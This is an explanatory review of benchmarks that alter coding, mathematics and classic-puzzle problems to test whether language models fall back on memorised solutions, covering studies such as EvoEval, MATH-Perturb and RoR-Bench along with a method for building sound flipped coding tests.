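By 2024, solutions to HumanEval were easy to find online. *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (Xia, Deng and Zhang, 2024) introduces EvoEval, a benchmark made by using GPT-4 to transform HumanEval problems. It includes five sets of 100 altered problems. One set, SUBTLE, makes one minor change to each problem, such as inverting or replacing a requirement. For example, one original problem is to count the vowels in a word, and the altered version is to count only the lowercase vowels, which changes the correct answer for "Apple" from two to one.

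GPT-4 wrote each altered problem and a solution, and the researchers ran the solution on test inputs to get the expected outputs. GPT-4 then corrected the examples in the problem text and solved the problem again. If the two solutions gave different outputs, GPT-4 revised the text and repeated the process. Comparing outputs can miss a mistake that GPT-4 makes in both solutions, but the researchers also checked every problem and solution by hand.

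Across 51 models, scores on SUBTLE's 100 altered problems were on average 24.0 per cent lower than on the original versions. Xia and colleagues also report a fall of 5.0 per cent, which is smaller because it compares the altered problems with all 164 originals, including 64 harder ones that were not altered. The strongest models lost less than average. GPT-4-Turbo solved 82 of the SUBTLE problems and Claude 3 solved 81, so they would have lost only 18 and 19 problems even if they had solved every original.

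EvoEval's headline result, an average fall of 39.4 per cent, is weak evidence of reversion. It combines SUBTLE with sets in which problems gain requirements (a fall of 58.7 per cent), are retold in unusual ways (50.2), are merged in pairs (78.1) or come with helper functions (4.9). Most of these changes make a problem harder, so a model can fail without repeating the old solution.

Rewording alone had a smaller effect than the changes in SUBTLE. Models trained to follow instructions scored 3.4 per cent lower when GPT-4 lengthened the problem text and 4.0 per cent lower when it shortened the text. Most of the fall on SUBTLE therefore probably comes from the changed requirements, but the scores don't show how many of the failing programs would have solved the original problem.

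### Changing the solution first

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, had GPT-5 first change one piece of logic in a correct solution, then write a matching problem text that stayed close to the original wording. They did this for all 378 short exercises in the MBPP+ benchmark and all 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, which are more demanding and use many programming libraries.

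One MBPP+ exercise is to compute the nth decagonal number, which is the number of dots in a pattern of nested ten-sided figures and equals 4n² − 3n. The altered exercise uses twelve-sided figures, so the formula becomes 5n² − 4n. For n = 3, the answer changes from 27 to 33.

Four experienced programmers reviewed every pair of tasks. They judged the altered version about as hard as the original for 91 per cent of pairs on MBPP+ and 79 per cent on BigCodeBench. The rest were almost evenly split between easier and harder. As a control, the researchers had GPT-5 reword each original without changing its meaning. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 model.

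| Benchmark | Model size (billion parameters) | Original (%) | Reworded (%) | Altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 0.5 | 40 | 42 | 29 |
| MBPP+ | 7 | 69 | 69 | 63 |
| MBPP+ | 32 | 75 | 76 | 77 |
| BigCodeBench | 1.5 | 23 | 24 | 10 |
| BigCodeBench | 7 | 38 | 35 | 20 |
| BigCodeBench | 32 | 44 | 41 | 27 |

The largest model did slightly better on the altered versions of the short exercises than on the originals, but even its score fell by more than a third on BigCodeBench. The newest models in the study also lost much more of their scores on BigCodeBench than on the short exercises. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, lost 3 per cent of its score on MBPP+ and 40 per cent on BigCodeBench.

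Models may find it harder to adapt on harder tasks, but the tests could also explain part of the difference. For MBPP+, the researchers kept the official test inputs and ran the new solutions on them to get the new expected answers. For BigCodeBench, they had to build new tests. They confirmed that each new solution passed its tests, but the human reviewers rated only the problem texts and solutions. An overly narrow test could therefore have rejected other correct programs without anyone noticing. The rewording control can't rule this out, because the reworded tasks kept their original tests.

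Flipped objectives were not especially difficult. Zhang and colleagues put changes such as "max" to "min", or ascending to descending order, in a category called logic reversal. On MBPP+, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 solved 49 of the 68 original problems in this category and 55 of the altered versions. Changed constraints, such as a different limit in a loop, were harder: the same model solved 55 of the 86 originals but only 42 of the altered versions. On BigCodeBench, the model solved 22 of the 50 original logic-reversal problems and 14 of the altered versions, about the same relative fall as on the other kinds of change.

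### Does the new code resemble the old solution?

To find out whether failing models were repeating familiar code, Zhang and colleagues compared each program for an altered task with the original solution. Their similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and averages two measures, one of the programs' structure and one of their text. They combine it with the fall in accuracy:

index = average similarity × (1 − accuracy on altered tasks / accuracy on originals)

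The index, which the researchers call the Harmful Memorization Index, is zero if accuracy rises. They stress that a high value doesn't prove that a task was in the training data. A high value also doesn't prove that the model reverted to the old solution. In one BigCodeBench task, the model must find the k largest numbers in a list, and in the altered version it must find the k smallest. The new reference solution differs from the old one only in using "nsmallest" instead of "nlargest". A model that adapts perfectly can therefore write code almost identical to the old solution, and its similarity score will be nearly as high as that of a model that repeated the old solution.

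The problem affects the paper's finding about training. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, training it further to reproduce BigCodeBench solutions, and then tested it on held-out tasks. Its accuracy on the original tasks rose from 25.9 to 27.6 per cent, while its index rose from 0.072 to 0.182. Most of that increase came from similarity, which rose from 0.19 to 0.41, while the relative fall in accuracy on altered tasks grew only from 37 to 44 per cent. A model trained on reference solutions will tend to write in their style whether or not its answer is right, so the index exaggerates how much worse it became at adapting. Training that rewarded the model for passing tests left both numbers nearly unchanged.

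Code can also do the same thing as an old solution without looking like it. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* compares two versions of Olmo-3-32B, only one of which had trained on certain pieces of code. Comparing what the programs did when run showed that the trained version reproduced logic that text comparisons missed. The study didn't alter the tasks, but its method suggests that reversion could be detected better by running the model's program on the original task's tests.

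There appear to be no results of this kind for the leading models of 2026. The closest come from *BenchEvolver* (2026), a system that also changes the solution first and requires that the old method no longer suffice. GPT-5.5 solved 97.1 per cent of a set of 43 difficult LiveCodeBench problems but only 62.3 per cent of the 55 new problems derived from them. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 96.5 to 56.8 per cent. But the system deliberately makes problems harder and keeps a new one only if models fail it more often than the original, so lower scores are guaranteed by design and aren't evidence that models revert to the old method.

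### When the familiar solution is still correct

In constraint programming, a person states the conditions a solution must meet, and a separate program searches for one. Pellegrino and Mauro (2025), in *When Words Change the Model*, asked GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 to write such formulations for Sudoku and ten problems from a standard library. They moved each problem to a new setting, then added a distracting sentence. They meant both changes to leave the correct formulation unchanged, so these are reworded tasks, not altered ones.

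| Model | Original (of 11) | New setting | New setting and distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

The researchers see these drops as a sign that the models rely on memorised formulations. Yet a model that recognised the classic problem and repeated its usual formulation would have been right. One example is the Golomb ruler, a puzzle about placing marks so that no two pairs are the same distance apart. The new version is about signal beacons along a path and includes distracting details about their ranges and costs. DeepSeek-R1 pointed out the similarity and kept the standard formulation, while GPT-4 and Claude 4 added a constraint for the costs.

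Many of the failures came from following the new wording. The Sudoku version describes placing queens in nine kinds of clothing on a board, and the distraction is a request for as many kinds of clothing as possible. All three models wrote a maximisation problem. Pellegrino and Mauro marked this as wrong because Sudoku has nothing to maximise, although the text included an instruction to maximise. A model that ignored that instruction and reverted to ordinary Sudoku would have passed.

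Irrelevant details misled the models less when the text gave an explicit formula. In one problem, the task was to find a sequence of +1s and −1s that minimises a stated measure of how much the sequence repeats itself. When the researchers rewrote it as a problem about rhythm and added a remark about loudness, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 still followed the formula, but Claude 4 added an unnecessary condition that made its formulation incorrect.

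The study is too small for precise comparisons, with eleven problems and one attempt per model. The researchers also judged the formulations by hand and acknowledge that some rewritten problems may not be equivalent to the originals.

### How to build a sound flipped coding test

Suppose the original task is to find the length of the longest run of identical letters in a string. For "aaabb", the answer is 3. The flipped objective is to find the length of the shortest run, so the answer becomes 2.

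1. Rewrite the whole specification, including the examples, and give the function a neutral name. Check the definitions as well, because a flip can expose a gap that didn't matter before. When looking for the longest run, it makes no difference whether the "aa" inside "aaa" counts as a run. When looking for the shortest, it does, because if part of a run counts, a single letter is always a run and the answer is always 1. The new text has to define a run as a block that can't be extended in either direction. It should also rule out empty strings, which have no runs.

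2. Write a new reference solution and check it independently. In *BenchEvolver*, a model writes a slow but simple solution from the problem text alone, and the system compares its output with that of the reference. A disagreement can reveal a bug or an unclear text. If a language model generates the tasks, it may be safer to change the solution first and write the text afterwards. When GPT-5.4-mini did this in the full *BenchEvolver* system, a later check by another model rated 97.7 per cent of the accepted problems as valid, compared with 79.3 per cent when it started from the problem text.

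3. Generate inputs and run both the old and the new reference solution on them. "aabb" gives 2 either way, so it can't detect a reversion, but "aaabb" can. Some inputs should also expose partial adaptations. A typical program for the longest run starts with a record of 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a longer run. A model that changes only "max" to "min" will leave the record at 0 and return 0 for every string. On "aaabb", the four likely results are all different: 2 is correct, 3 is a reversion, 0 is a partial adaptation, and 1 suggests that the model misread what counts as a run.

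4. Run the old solution on the complete set of new tests and confirm that it fails. This catches both stored answers that nobody updated and inputs that don't separate the two tasks. In the exercise about ten-sided and twelve-sided figures, for example, both formulas give 1 when n = 1, so a test set with only that input would let the old solution pass.

5. After testing a model, run its failed programs on the original task's tests. A program that fails the new tests but passes all the old ones is a reversion, provided the old tests are thorough. Counting these programs makes it possible to calculate the reversion rate. Karmakar and colleagues report only that Codex gave the original solution "often".

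## Mathematics problems run backwards or changed so the usual method fails

Reversion is easier to count in mathematics than in programming because most math problems have a single number as their answer. A researcher only has to check whether a model's wrong answer matches the answer to the original problem. Zhao and colleagues did this for 20 models on reversed problems and found that reversion was rare.

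### Reversing a word problem

Suppose a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50. How many rolls are left? The answer is 6 × 12 − 50 = 22. The reversed problem supplies the 22 and hides the 12. A baker puts an equal number of rolls on each of 6 trays, sells 50 and has 22 left. How many rolls were on each tray? The answer is now (22 + 50) / 6 = 12. A model that answers 22 has reverted to the original problem's answer.

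Several groups were already reversing problems in 2023. *Fill in the Blank* (2023) defines the task in much the same way. *MetaMath* (2023) replaces a number in the problem with x, then adds a sentence that gives the original answer and asks for x. Models trained with earlier methods did much worse on these backward questions. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (2023) uses the same added sentence to check a model's answers. The model proposes several answers to the ordinary problem, and an answer gains support each time the model can use it to recover the number replaced by x.

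These backward questions read oddly because they still contain the original question. The baker's problem would include the question of how many rolls are left, then its answer, 22, and then the question of what x is. Zhao and colleagues removed the leftover question and automated the procedure. In their notation, x is the original problem (not the unknown), y is its answer and v is the hidden number.

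1. A program lists the numbers in x, including those written as words, and hides one of them, v, at random.
2. It adds y to the text as a known fact and asks for v.
3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrites the result as a natural problem that doesn't reveal v.
4. A second copy of Gemini 3 Flash tries to solve the new problem. It can also report that the text leaks the answer or that several answers are possible.
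5. A program accepts the problem only if the second copy's answer equals v. Otherwise the procedure tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

The check for several answers matters because rounding loses information. Suppose the baker's problem asked how many bags of 5 the leftover rolls would fill. The answer would be 4, but if the 50 were hidden, any whole number from 48 to 52 would fit. It can also be hard to keep the rest of a problem from revealing the hidden number. One competition problem seats 7 people at a round table so that no two of "the 3 people Pierre, Rosa, and Thomas" are neighbours. Hiding the 3 doesn't work because a solver can count the names.

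The procedure worked for 1,528 of 1,540 problems. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a reversed problem enters the set only if Gemini 3 Flash solves it, so some valid problems that are too hard for that model are left out. The original problems did not have to pass this filter.

### No general fall in scores

Zhao and colleagues tested 20 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from families such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek-R1, on six benchmarks. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MGSM has similar ones in eleven languages. MATH-500 and AIME come from American school competitions, and AgentCoMa mixes arithmetic with common sense. The averages below come from the models' published scores. The last column gives the share of all responses to the reversed problems that matched the original answer.

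| Benchmark | Reversed problems | Original, average (%) | Reversed, average (%) | Models that did worse (of 20) | Original answer given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 15 | 1.4 |
| MGSM | 1,100 | 61.9 | 61.1 | 8 | 1.8 |
| MATH-500 | 100 | 55.7 | 55.9 | 7 | 2.9 |
| AgentCoMa | 176 | 43.7 | 38.8 | 14 | 0.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 28 | 20.9 | 18.3 | 12 | 1.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 28 | 14.1 | 22.7 | 6 | 0.4 |

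Individual models' scores changed much more, in both directions. DeepSeek-R1-32B fell from 56.8 to 37.5 per cent on AIME 2024, while Gemma3-27B rose from 16.4 to 43.6 per cent on AIME 2025. Each AIME set has only 28 problems, so these changes amount to about five and eight problems.

The gains on AIME 2025 probably do not reflect better reasoning. The same model, Llama 3.1 70B, solved 1.1 per cent of the original problems and 23.2 per cent of the reversed ones. Zhao and colleagues point to the low starting scores and the small number of problems. The reversed problems may also be easier to guess, because an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, while the answer to a reversed problem is a number from the original text, which will often be small.

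Some of the losses may also be due to the limit on response length. The researchers cut off responses at 4,096 tokens (fragments of words), or 8,192 on AIME, which is tight for models that write long chains of thought. All six models that did worse on AIME 2025 belong to families trained to reason at length. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored lower on the original MATH-500 problems than the 4-billion one, 62.2 against 72.2 per cent, which would make sense if the larger model often reached the limit. If a reversed problem takes longer to work through, a model could fail it without making a mistake. The paper doesn't report how many responses were cut off.

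The most informative result may be that scores did not fall when MATH-500 problems were reversed, because there is direct evidence that some models have memorised that benchmark. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models only the beginning of each problem, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered 31 per cent correctly with the shortest openings tested. Yet in Zhao and colleagues' test, the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models did no worse on the reversed problems. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 59.0 per cent on both sets, and the 32-billion-parameter version rose from 65.1 to 67.9 per cent. Contamination evidently doesn't prevent a model from solving the reversed problem.

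### What a stable average hides

A model can keep the same score while solving different problems. Zhao and colleagues sort each pair into one of four types, according to whether most of the model's ten responses were correct:

| | Reversed problem solved | Reversed problem failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Original solved** | TT | TF |
| **Original failed** | FT | FF |

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 original problems and 60 of their reversed versions. It may have solved both versions of the same 60 problems, or it may have solved only the original in 15 pairs and only the reversed version in 15 others. The second case has 45 TT pairs, 15 TF, 15 FT and 25 FF, so the result differs between versions in 30 pairs even though the overall accuracy is the same.

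In the paper's breakdown across models on MATH-500, 51.7 per cent of original problems and 53.9 per cent of reversed ones count as solved. In 13.5 per cent of pairs, models solved the original but not the reversed problem. If all three figures use the same rule, models solved both problems in 38.2 per cent of pairs, only the reversed one in 15.7 per cent and neither in 32.6 per cent. On that basis, they failed about a quarter of the reversed problems whose originals they had solved. Random variation between attempts probably accounts for some of these failures.

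Zhao and colleagues also found that related models tend to fail on the same pairs. For every two models, they divided the number of TF problems the models shared by the number that at least one of them had. On MATH-500, this ratio averaged 0.38 for models from the same family and 0.18 for models from different families. They argue that if the reversed problems were simply harder, all families should have failed on the same ones, and they suggest that shared training data or memorised answers could explain the overlap. But related models also share strengths and weaknesses in ordinary mathematics, and a problem can only count as TF if the model solved the original. Models in the same family would therefore probably share some TF problems even without memorisation.

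Difficulty seems to explain many of the failures on MATH-500. The researchers measure a reversed problem's difficulty as the share of responses across models that got it wrong. TF problems on MATH-500 averaged 0.72, compared with about 0.46 for all the reversed problems. The researchers also attribute the failures on AIME 2025 to difficulty, but the evidence there is weaker, because TF problems averaged 0.80 and all reversed problems averaged about 0.78.

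### How often models gave the original answer

Zhao and colleagues call it "answer anchoring" when a model gives the original answer to a reversed problem. This accounts for only a small part of the failures. On GSM8K, 23 per cent of responses to the reversed problems were wrong, and about one in sixteen of those (1.4 per cent of all responses) matched the original answer. On AIME 2025, 0.4 per cent of responses matched it, or about 22 of 5,600.

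Some of these matches are probably due to chance, especially on school word problems, where both wrong answers and original answers are often small whole numbers. Zhao and colleagues note that the rates are lower on newer benchmarks, which models are less likely to have seen in training. Memory could explain the lower rates, but chance matches should also be rarer on AIME, where answers are spread over a much wider range. The paper gives no estimate of the chance rate.

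A model can also copy the original answer from the prompt. The reversed baker's problem states that 22 rolls are left, so a model might wrongly answer 22 without having seen the original problem. Every reversed problem has this weakness because it has to state the original answer.

Wording affects how often models repeat the original answer. When the researchers skipped the rewriting step and left both the original and the new question in the GSM8K problems, models gave the original answer in 5.7 per cent of responses, four times as often as with the rewritten text. Stronger memories can't easily explain the difference, because the underlying problems were the same. The models may simply have answered the original question instead of the new one.

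Two comparisons with tests that don't state the old answer also suggest caution. The paper claims that models give the original answer more often on reversed problems than on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. This is true of the crude version, but the rate on the rewritten problems was 1.4 per cent, slightly lower than the 1.8 per cent on GSM-Symbolic. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Gemini typically repeated its earlier answer less than 10 per cent of the time after the researchers edited numbers in MGSM problems, which they took as a sign that the model had detected the edits.

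In the paper's most striking example, the model reaches the correct answer and then abandons it. The answer to the original problem was 20, and the answer to the reversed problem was −1. The model calculated 100 − 101 = −1, wrote that a number of feet cannot be negative, and changed the calculation to "100-|-1|=20", which actually equals 99. Nothing in the calculation leads to 20, so the model must have taken that number from somewhere else and fitted the calculation to it.

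Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign of memorisation, and it is better evidence than a matching answer alone. But the reversed problem also stated the number 20, and the model had good reason to doubt a negative length. Such cases are also rare. The researchers found arithmetic inconsistencies in 16.9 per cent of the matching responses on GSM8K, or about 0.2 per cent of all responses.

Another figure counts against memory as the main cause. If models were recalling answers, they should revert most often on problems whose originals they can solve. But only 1.5 per cent of the TF failures on MATH-500 repeated the original answer, which would put the reversion rate at about 0.4 per cent. The 1.5 per cent figure comes from a breakdown with at least one error, because it gives average accuracy on the original AgentCoMa problems as 1.6 per cent, while the main results average 43.7 per cent. Zhao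 and colleagues call their evidence on memorisation "suggestive rather than conclusive" and say that confirming it would require access to training data.

Changing a second number before reversing the problem would separate copying from memory, because the text would then state a different result. If the baker sells 38 rolls, 34 are left, and the answer to the reversed problem is still 12. A model that answers 34 has probably copied it from the prompt. The number 22 appears only in the original problem, so if models give it more often than chance predicts, they are probably recalling it.

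### Training on reversed problems

Reversed problems have known answers, so they can also be used for training. Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 GSM8K problems to train four small models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. In one version, each problem appeared with its reversed counterpart, while in the other, each problem appeared twice to keep the amount of data equal.

The researchers report that training with reversed problems beat training with duplicates in 17 of 24 comparisons (four models on six benchmarks), but their published scores show 18 wins, five losses and a tie. Most of the gains are small, with an average of 0.9 percentage points. The largest was on MGSM, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 41.4 per cent with reversed problems and 36.1 per cent with duplicates. On AIME 2024, Llama 3.2 3B's score doubled from 1.8 to 3.6 per cent, but that is a rise from about five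 correct responses out of 280 to about ten.

Two features of the design weaken the result. For each benchmark, the researchers used whichever saved version of the model scored best on that benchmark, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The reversed set also contained 1,000 new problems while the duplicated set contained none, so variety alone could have helped. A third group trained on 1,000 additional ordinary problems would have tested that. The scores are also for ordinary problems, so they don't show whether the models became better at reversed ones.

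*Construting Reverse Thinking* (2026) reports a similarly modest benefit from training models to reason backwards. Its model of about 1.5 billion parameters had an average accuracy at least 1.8 per cent higher than other models of that size. Its best model, which is larger, reasoned backwards on 12 per cent of GSM8K problems but on 79 per cent of a set made up mainly of backward problems. It had apparently learned to choose the direction that suited the problem.

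### Problems whose usual method no longer works

Reversing a problem often leaves its equation unchanged. Both versions of the baker problem use 6 × 12 − 50 = 22, and the model only has to solve for a different number. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of adaptation because it makes small edits that cause the original method to fail.

The researchers started with 279 problems from the most difficult level of the MATH benchmark. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each problem. The simple version has a new answer but can be solved with the same method. The hard version needs a different method, though it looks almost as similar to the original as the simple version does. A second person checked every answer, and the researchers rechecked every problem where the answer from OpenAI's o1-mini differed from the answer key.

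In one original problem, three of the ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give a presentation, and the task is to find the probability that they sat in consecutive seats. Of the 120 ways to choose three people, 10 give three in a row, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the first sat next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still be in a row, and the middle person must also present second, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36.

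Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet stated both new conditions correctly but treated them as meaning only three people in a row, and answered 1/12. It was right in half of its 20 attempts at this problem, and the researchers attribute 30 per cent of its mistakes to this misreading.

All 18 models scored lower on the hard versions than on the originals. The table shows seven of them. The last column counts the wrong answers to hard versions that matched the original answer.

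| Model | Original (%) | Simple (%) | Hard (%) | Original answer given, of all errors on hard versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 10 of 61 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 | 5 of 77 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 14 of 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 13 of 171 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 18 of 251 |
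| MetaMath-13B | 21.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 14 of 263 |

The simple versions serve as a control. The strongest models did about as well on them as on the originals, so these models weren't just recalling final answers. MetaMath-13B, from the *MetaMath* project, solved 32.3 per cent of the originals that came from MATH's training set but only 5.2 per cent of those from the test set. After simple edits, its score on the training problems fell to 7.3 per cent. Its training method included backward questions, but this evidently didn't stop it from depending on problems it had seen.

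The drop in accuracy on the hard versions is much less clear evidence of memorization, because these problems are harder by design. For instance, the students raised the degree of polynomials or made numbers too large for trial and error. Huang and colleagues therefore examined the models' errors, focusing on problems where a model had solved the original or the simple version but failed the hard one.

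They inspected 20 errors from each of two models and judged that reliance on the original problem or its method had caused eight of o1-mini's errors (40 per cent) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25 per cent). With samples this small, the true shares could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 65 per cent for o1-mini and from about 10 to 50 per cent for Claude.

The researchers conclude that such errors become more prominent as models improve. They do make up a larger share of the stronger model's failures, but are not necessarily more numerous. Claude solved an easier version but failed the hard one on 115 problems, and o1-mini did so on 56. Applying the estimated shares gives about 29 such errors for Claude and 22 for o1-mini, or 10 and 8 per cent of the benchmark. The stronger model, o1-mini, may have carried over the old method slightly less often and made far fewer mistakes of other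 kinds.

Some of these errors don't produce the original answer. One original problem asks for all whole numbers n that satisfy an equation, and the hard version changes the equation and asks for only the smallest n. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but gave both solutions, 10 and 13, instead of just the smallest. The model had partially adapted, and a search for the original answer, 5, would have missed this error.

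Across all 18 models, 6.5 per cent of the errors on hard versions matched the original answer, compared with 4.5 per cent of those on simple versions. The prompts didn't contain the original answer, so the models couldn't have copied it from there. The simple versions, where the old method still works, provide a rough baseline, and the difference suggests that models' use of the old method explains some of the extra matches on the hard versions. The effect is small, and the researchers found only one case in which a model repeated its whole response to the original word for word.

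Huang and colleagues also tried putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped a great deal on the simple versions, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 58.4 to 83.2 per cent. On the hard versions, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had failed before but failed 24 it had solved, so its score stayed the same. The researchers attribute the new failures to the example misleading the model. Some would probably have occurred anyway, but the researchers did not repeat the run without the example to measure how many. With an unrelated example from the same branch of mathematics, o1-mini scored slightly lower, at 76.0 per cent. On the hard versions, 14 of the 15 models compared did better with the original problem than with the unrelated one.

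### Newer models

These models are all old, and the original problems are now too easy to distinguish the best models. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a public ranking, listed Gemini 3 Pro first with 96.4 per cent in January 2026, and the company has stopped running the benchmark on new models. Huang and colleagues later extended their tests to DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from early 2025. Nobody seems to have published MATH-Perturb scores for the leading models of 2026.

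Two studies from late 2025 come closest to testing whether GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro notice when a problem's usual method no longer works. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reworded competition problems without changing what they ask, and both models stayed within one percentage point of their original scores. *RIDE* (2025) made AMC and AIME problems harder, and most of the 23 models tested did worse, including GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores did not change, at 90 per cent on AIME and 100 per cent on AMC. However, a problem can become harder and still be solvable by its usual method, so neither study tests whether the models notice when that method fails.

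## Famous puzzles altered so the familiar answer is wrong

Models rarely gave the original answer when researchers reversed or edited mathematics problems, but they gave it more often when the original was a famous puzzle, probably because many websites print the same puzzle with the same solution. Three benchmarks test this. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoR-Bench, which changes a condition in simple problems, mostly at elementary-school level. Malek and colleagues (2025) edited well-known puzzles until the answer was obvious. *Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) presented several variants of each of 25 classic logic puzzles.

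### One word in a boat problem

In one of RoR-Bench's problems, a boat sails at 15 km/h in still water, and the current flows at 3 km/h. The boat travels downstream from A to B in 8 hours. How long does it take to return from B to A? The altered problem is the same except that the boat drifts from A to B in those 8 hours.

| Step | Original | Altered | OpenAI's o1 on the altered problem |
|---|---|---|---|
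| Speed from A to B | 15 + 3 = 18 km/h | 3 km/h | 18 km/h |
| Distance | 18 × 8 = 144 km | 3 × 8 = 24 km | 144 km |
| Speed from B to A | 15 − 3 = 12 km/h | 12 km/h | 12 km/h |
| Time to return | 12 hours | 2 hours | 12 hours |

o1 follows the familiar solution in its first step, adding the boat's own speed to the current's even though the boat is drifting. The rest of its arithmetic is correct. The summary of its chain of thought includes the 8-hour travel time but omits the drifting.

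o1 made the same mistake when Yan and colleagues replaced "drifting" with "floating". It recognised the change only when the question used both words, perhaps because it gave a single word too little weight or took it as a loose synonym for "travelling".

### A loss of about 60 points

RoR-Bench has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems, all in Chinese. Seventeen people collected the originals, mainly from brain-teaser blogs and children's puzzle collections. They then changed as few words as possible so that each problem needed a different solution and had only one reasonable answer. Changing only the numbers did not count. At least one moderator checked each pair.

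The researchers tested 23 models on the text problems. They ran two of the models both with and without a long chain of thought, for 25 set-ups in total. Each set-up had five attempts at every problem, and GPT-4o compared the answers with the stored ones.

| Model | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Altered, solved at least once in five attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 34.8 |
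| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 43.0 |
| o3-mini | 86.0 | 24.9 | 34.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 38.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 39.9 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9 | 21.3 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.3 | 13.2 | 23.4 |

The models lost an average of 52 percentage points. The paper's figure of about 60 comes from DeepSeek-R1, which lost 64, and o1, which lost 56. Chance explains little of this, because o1 failed 57 per cent of the altered problems on all five attempts. A long chain of thought didn't help Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 25.1 per cent with one and 26.8 per cent without.

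The paper doesn't report how often models solved the altered problem when they had solved the original, but the table gives an upper limit. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate is at most about 26 per cent (22.7 / 86.5), which assumes it also solved the original of every altered problem it got right. The reversion rate is unknown because nobody counted how many wrong answers matched the answers to the original problems.

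The marking is another weak point. GPT-4o, which judged the answers, solved only about a fifth of the altered problems itself. When marking, it tended to dispute the altered problem even when given the stored answer, so the researchers had to instruct it not to. They don't report comparing its marks with a person's.

At least one reference answer is also too narrow. In the original problem, four people who need 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to swim across a river share a swimming ring that holds two, and all of them must cross within 17 minutes. The standard solution sends the ring back and forth and takes exactly 17 minutes. The altered problem adds that only non-swimmers need the ring and that the first three people can swim. In its reference answer, the two slowest share the ring while the others swim, which takes 10 minutes. In an English translation, o1 still had someone carry the ring back,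 and the researchers count this as a failure. But the old schedule is still a valid answer, because the altered question asks only for a way to cross within 17 minutes.

The image problems, many of which show famous optical illusions, provide some evidence that recognising the original makes models do worse on the altered version. GPT-4.5, o1 and GPT-4o did best on the originals (87 to 91 per cent) and worst on the altered versions (15 to 19 per cent). Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 58 per cent on the originals but 34 per cent on the altered versions. In their responses, the OpenAI models were much more likely to describe where the image came from, while the Claude models usually didn't mention the illusion.

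### Problems with no solution

Thirty-two of the altered text problems have no solution, such as finding the ball with a different weight using an inaccurate balance. The best set-up, o1, recognised 13.8 per cent of these problems as unsolvable. Gemini 2.0 Pro recognised 9.4 per cent, o3-mini 6.3 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 3.1 per cent (5 correct responses out of 160).

A model may fail on the unsolvable problems without recalling any particular puzzle. Exercises in books and exams nearly always have an answer, so it may have learned to give one whatever the question. These problems also account for only a small part of the overall loss. Without them, DeepSeek-R1's score on the altered problems would rise from 23 to about 28 per cent, and o1's from 30 to about 34.

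### Famous puzzles made trivial

Malek and colleagues call their altered puzzles "unpuzzles". In one of the original puzzles, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes every third one (opening it if it's closed and closing it if it's open), and so on. At the end, 10 lockers are open. In the altered version, only the first two people walk past, so 50 lockers are open. Gemini answered 10 for both versions.

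The benchmark has 97 such pairs. Four people marked the answers and also looked for material that a model had wrongly carried over from the original puzzle. In the table below, the second-to-last column counts wrong answers whose solution was almost identical to the original one, and the last column counts wrong answers with other material from the original.

| Model | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Near-copies of the old solution | Other carried-over material |
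|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 | 40 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 31 | 32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 14 | 23 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 20 | 10 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | not classified | not classified |

In the paper's table, the losses range from 13 points for o3 to 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its text gives a range of 9.1 to 54. The researchers left o3 out of the classification because it often gave only a final answer.

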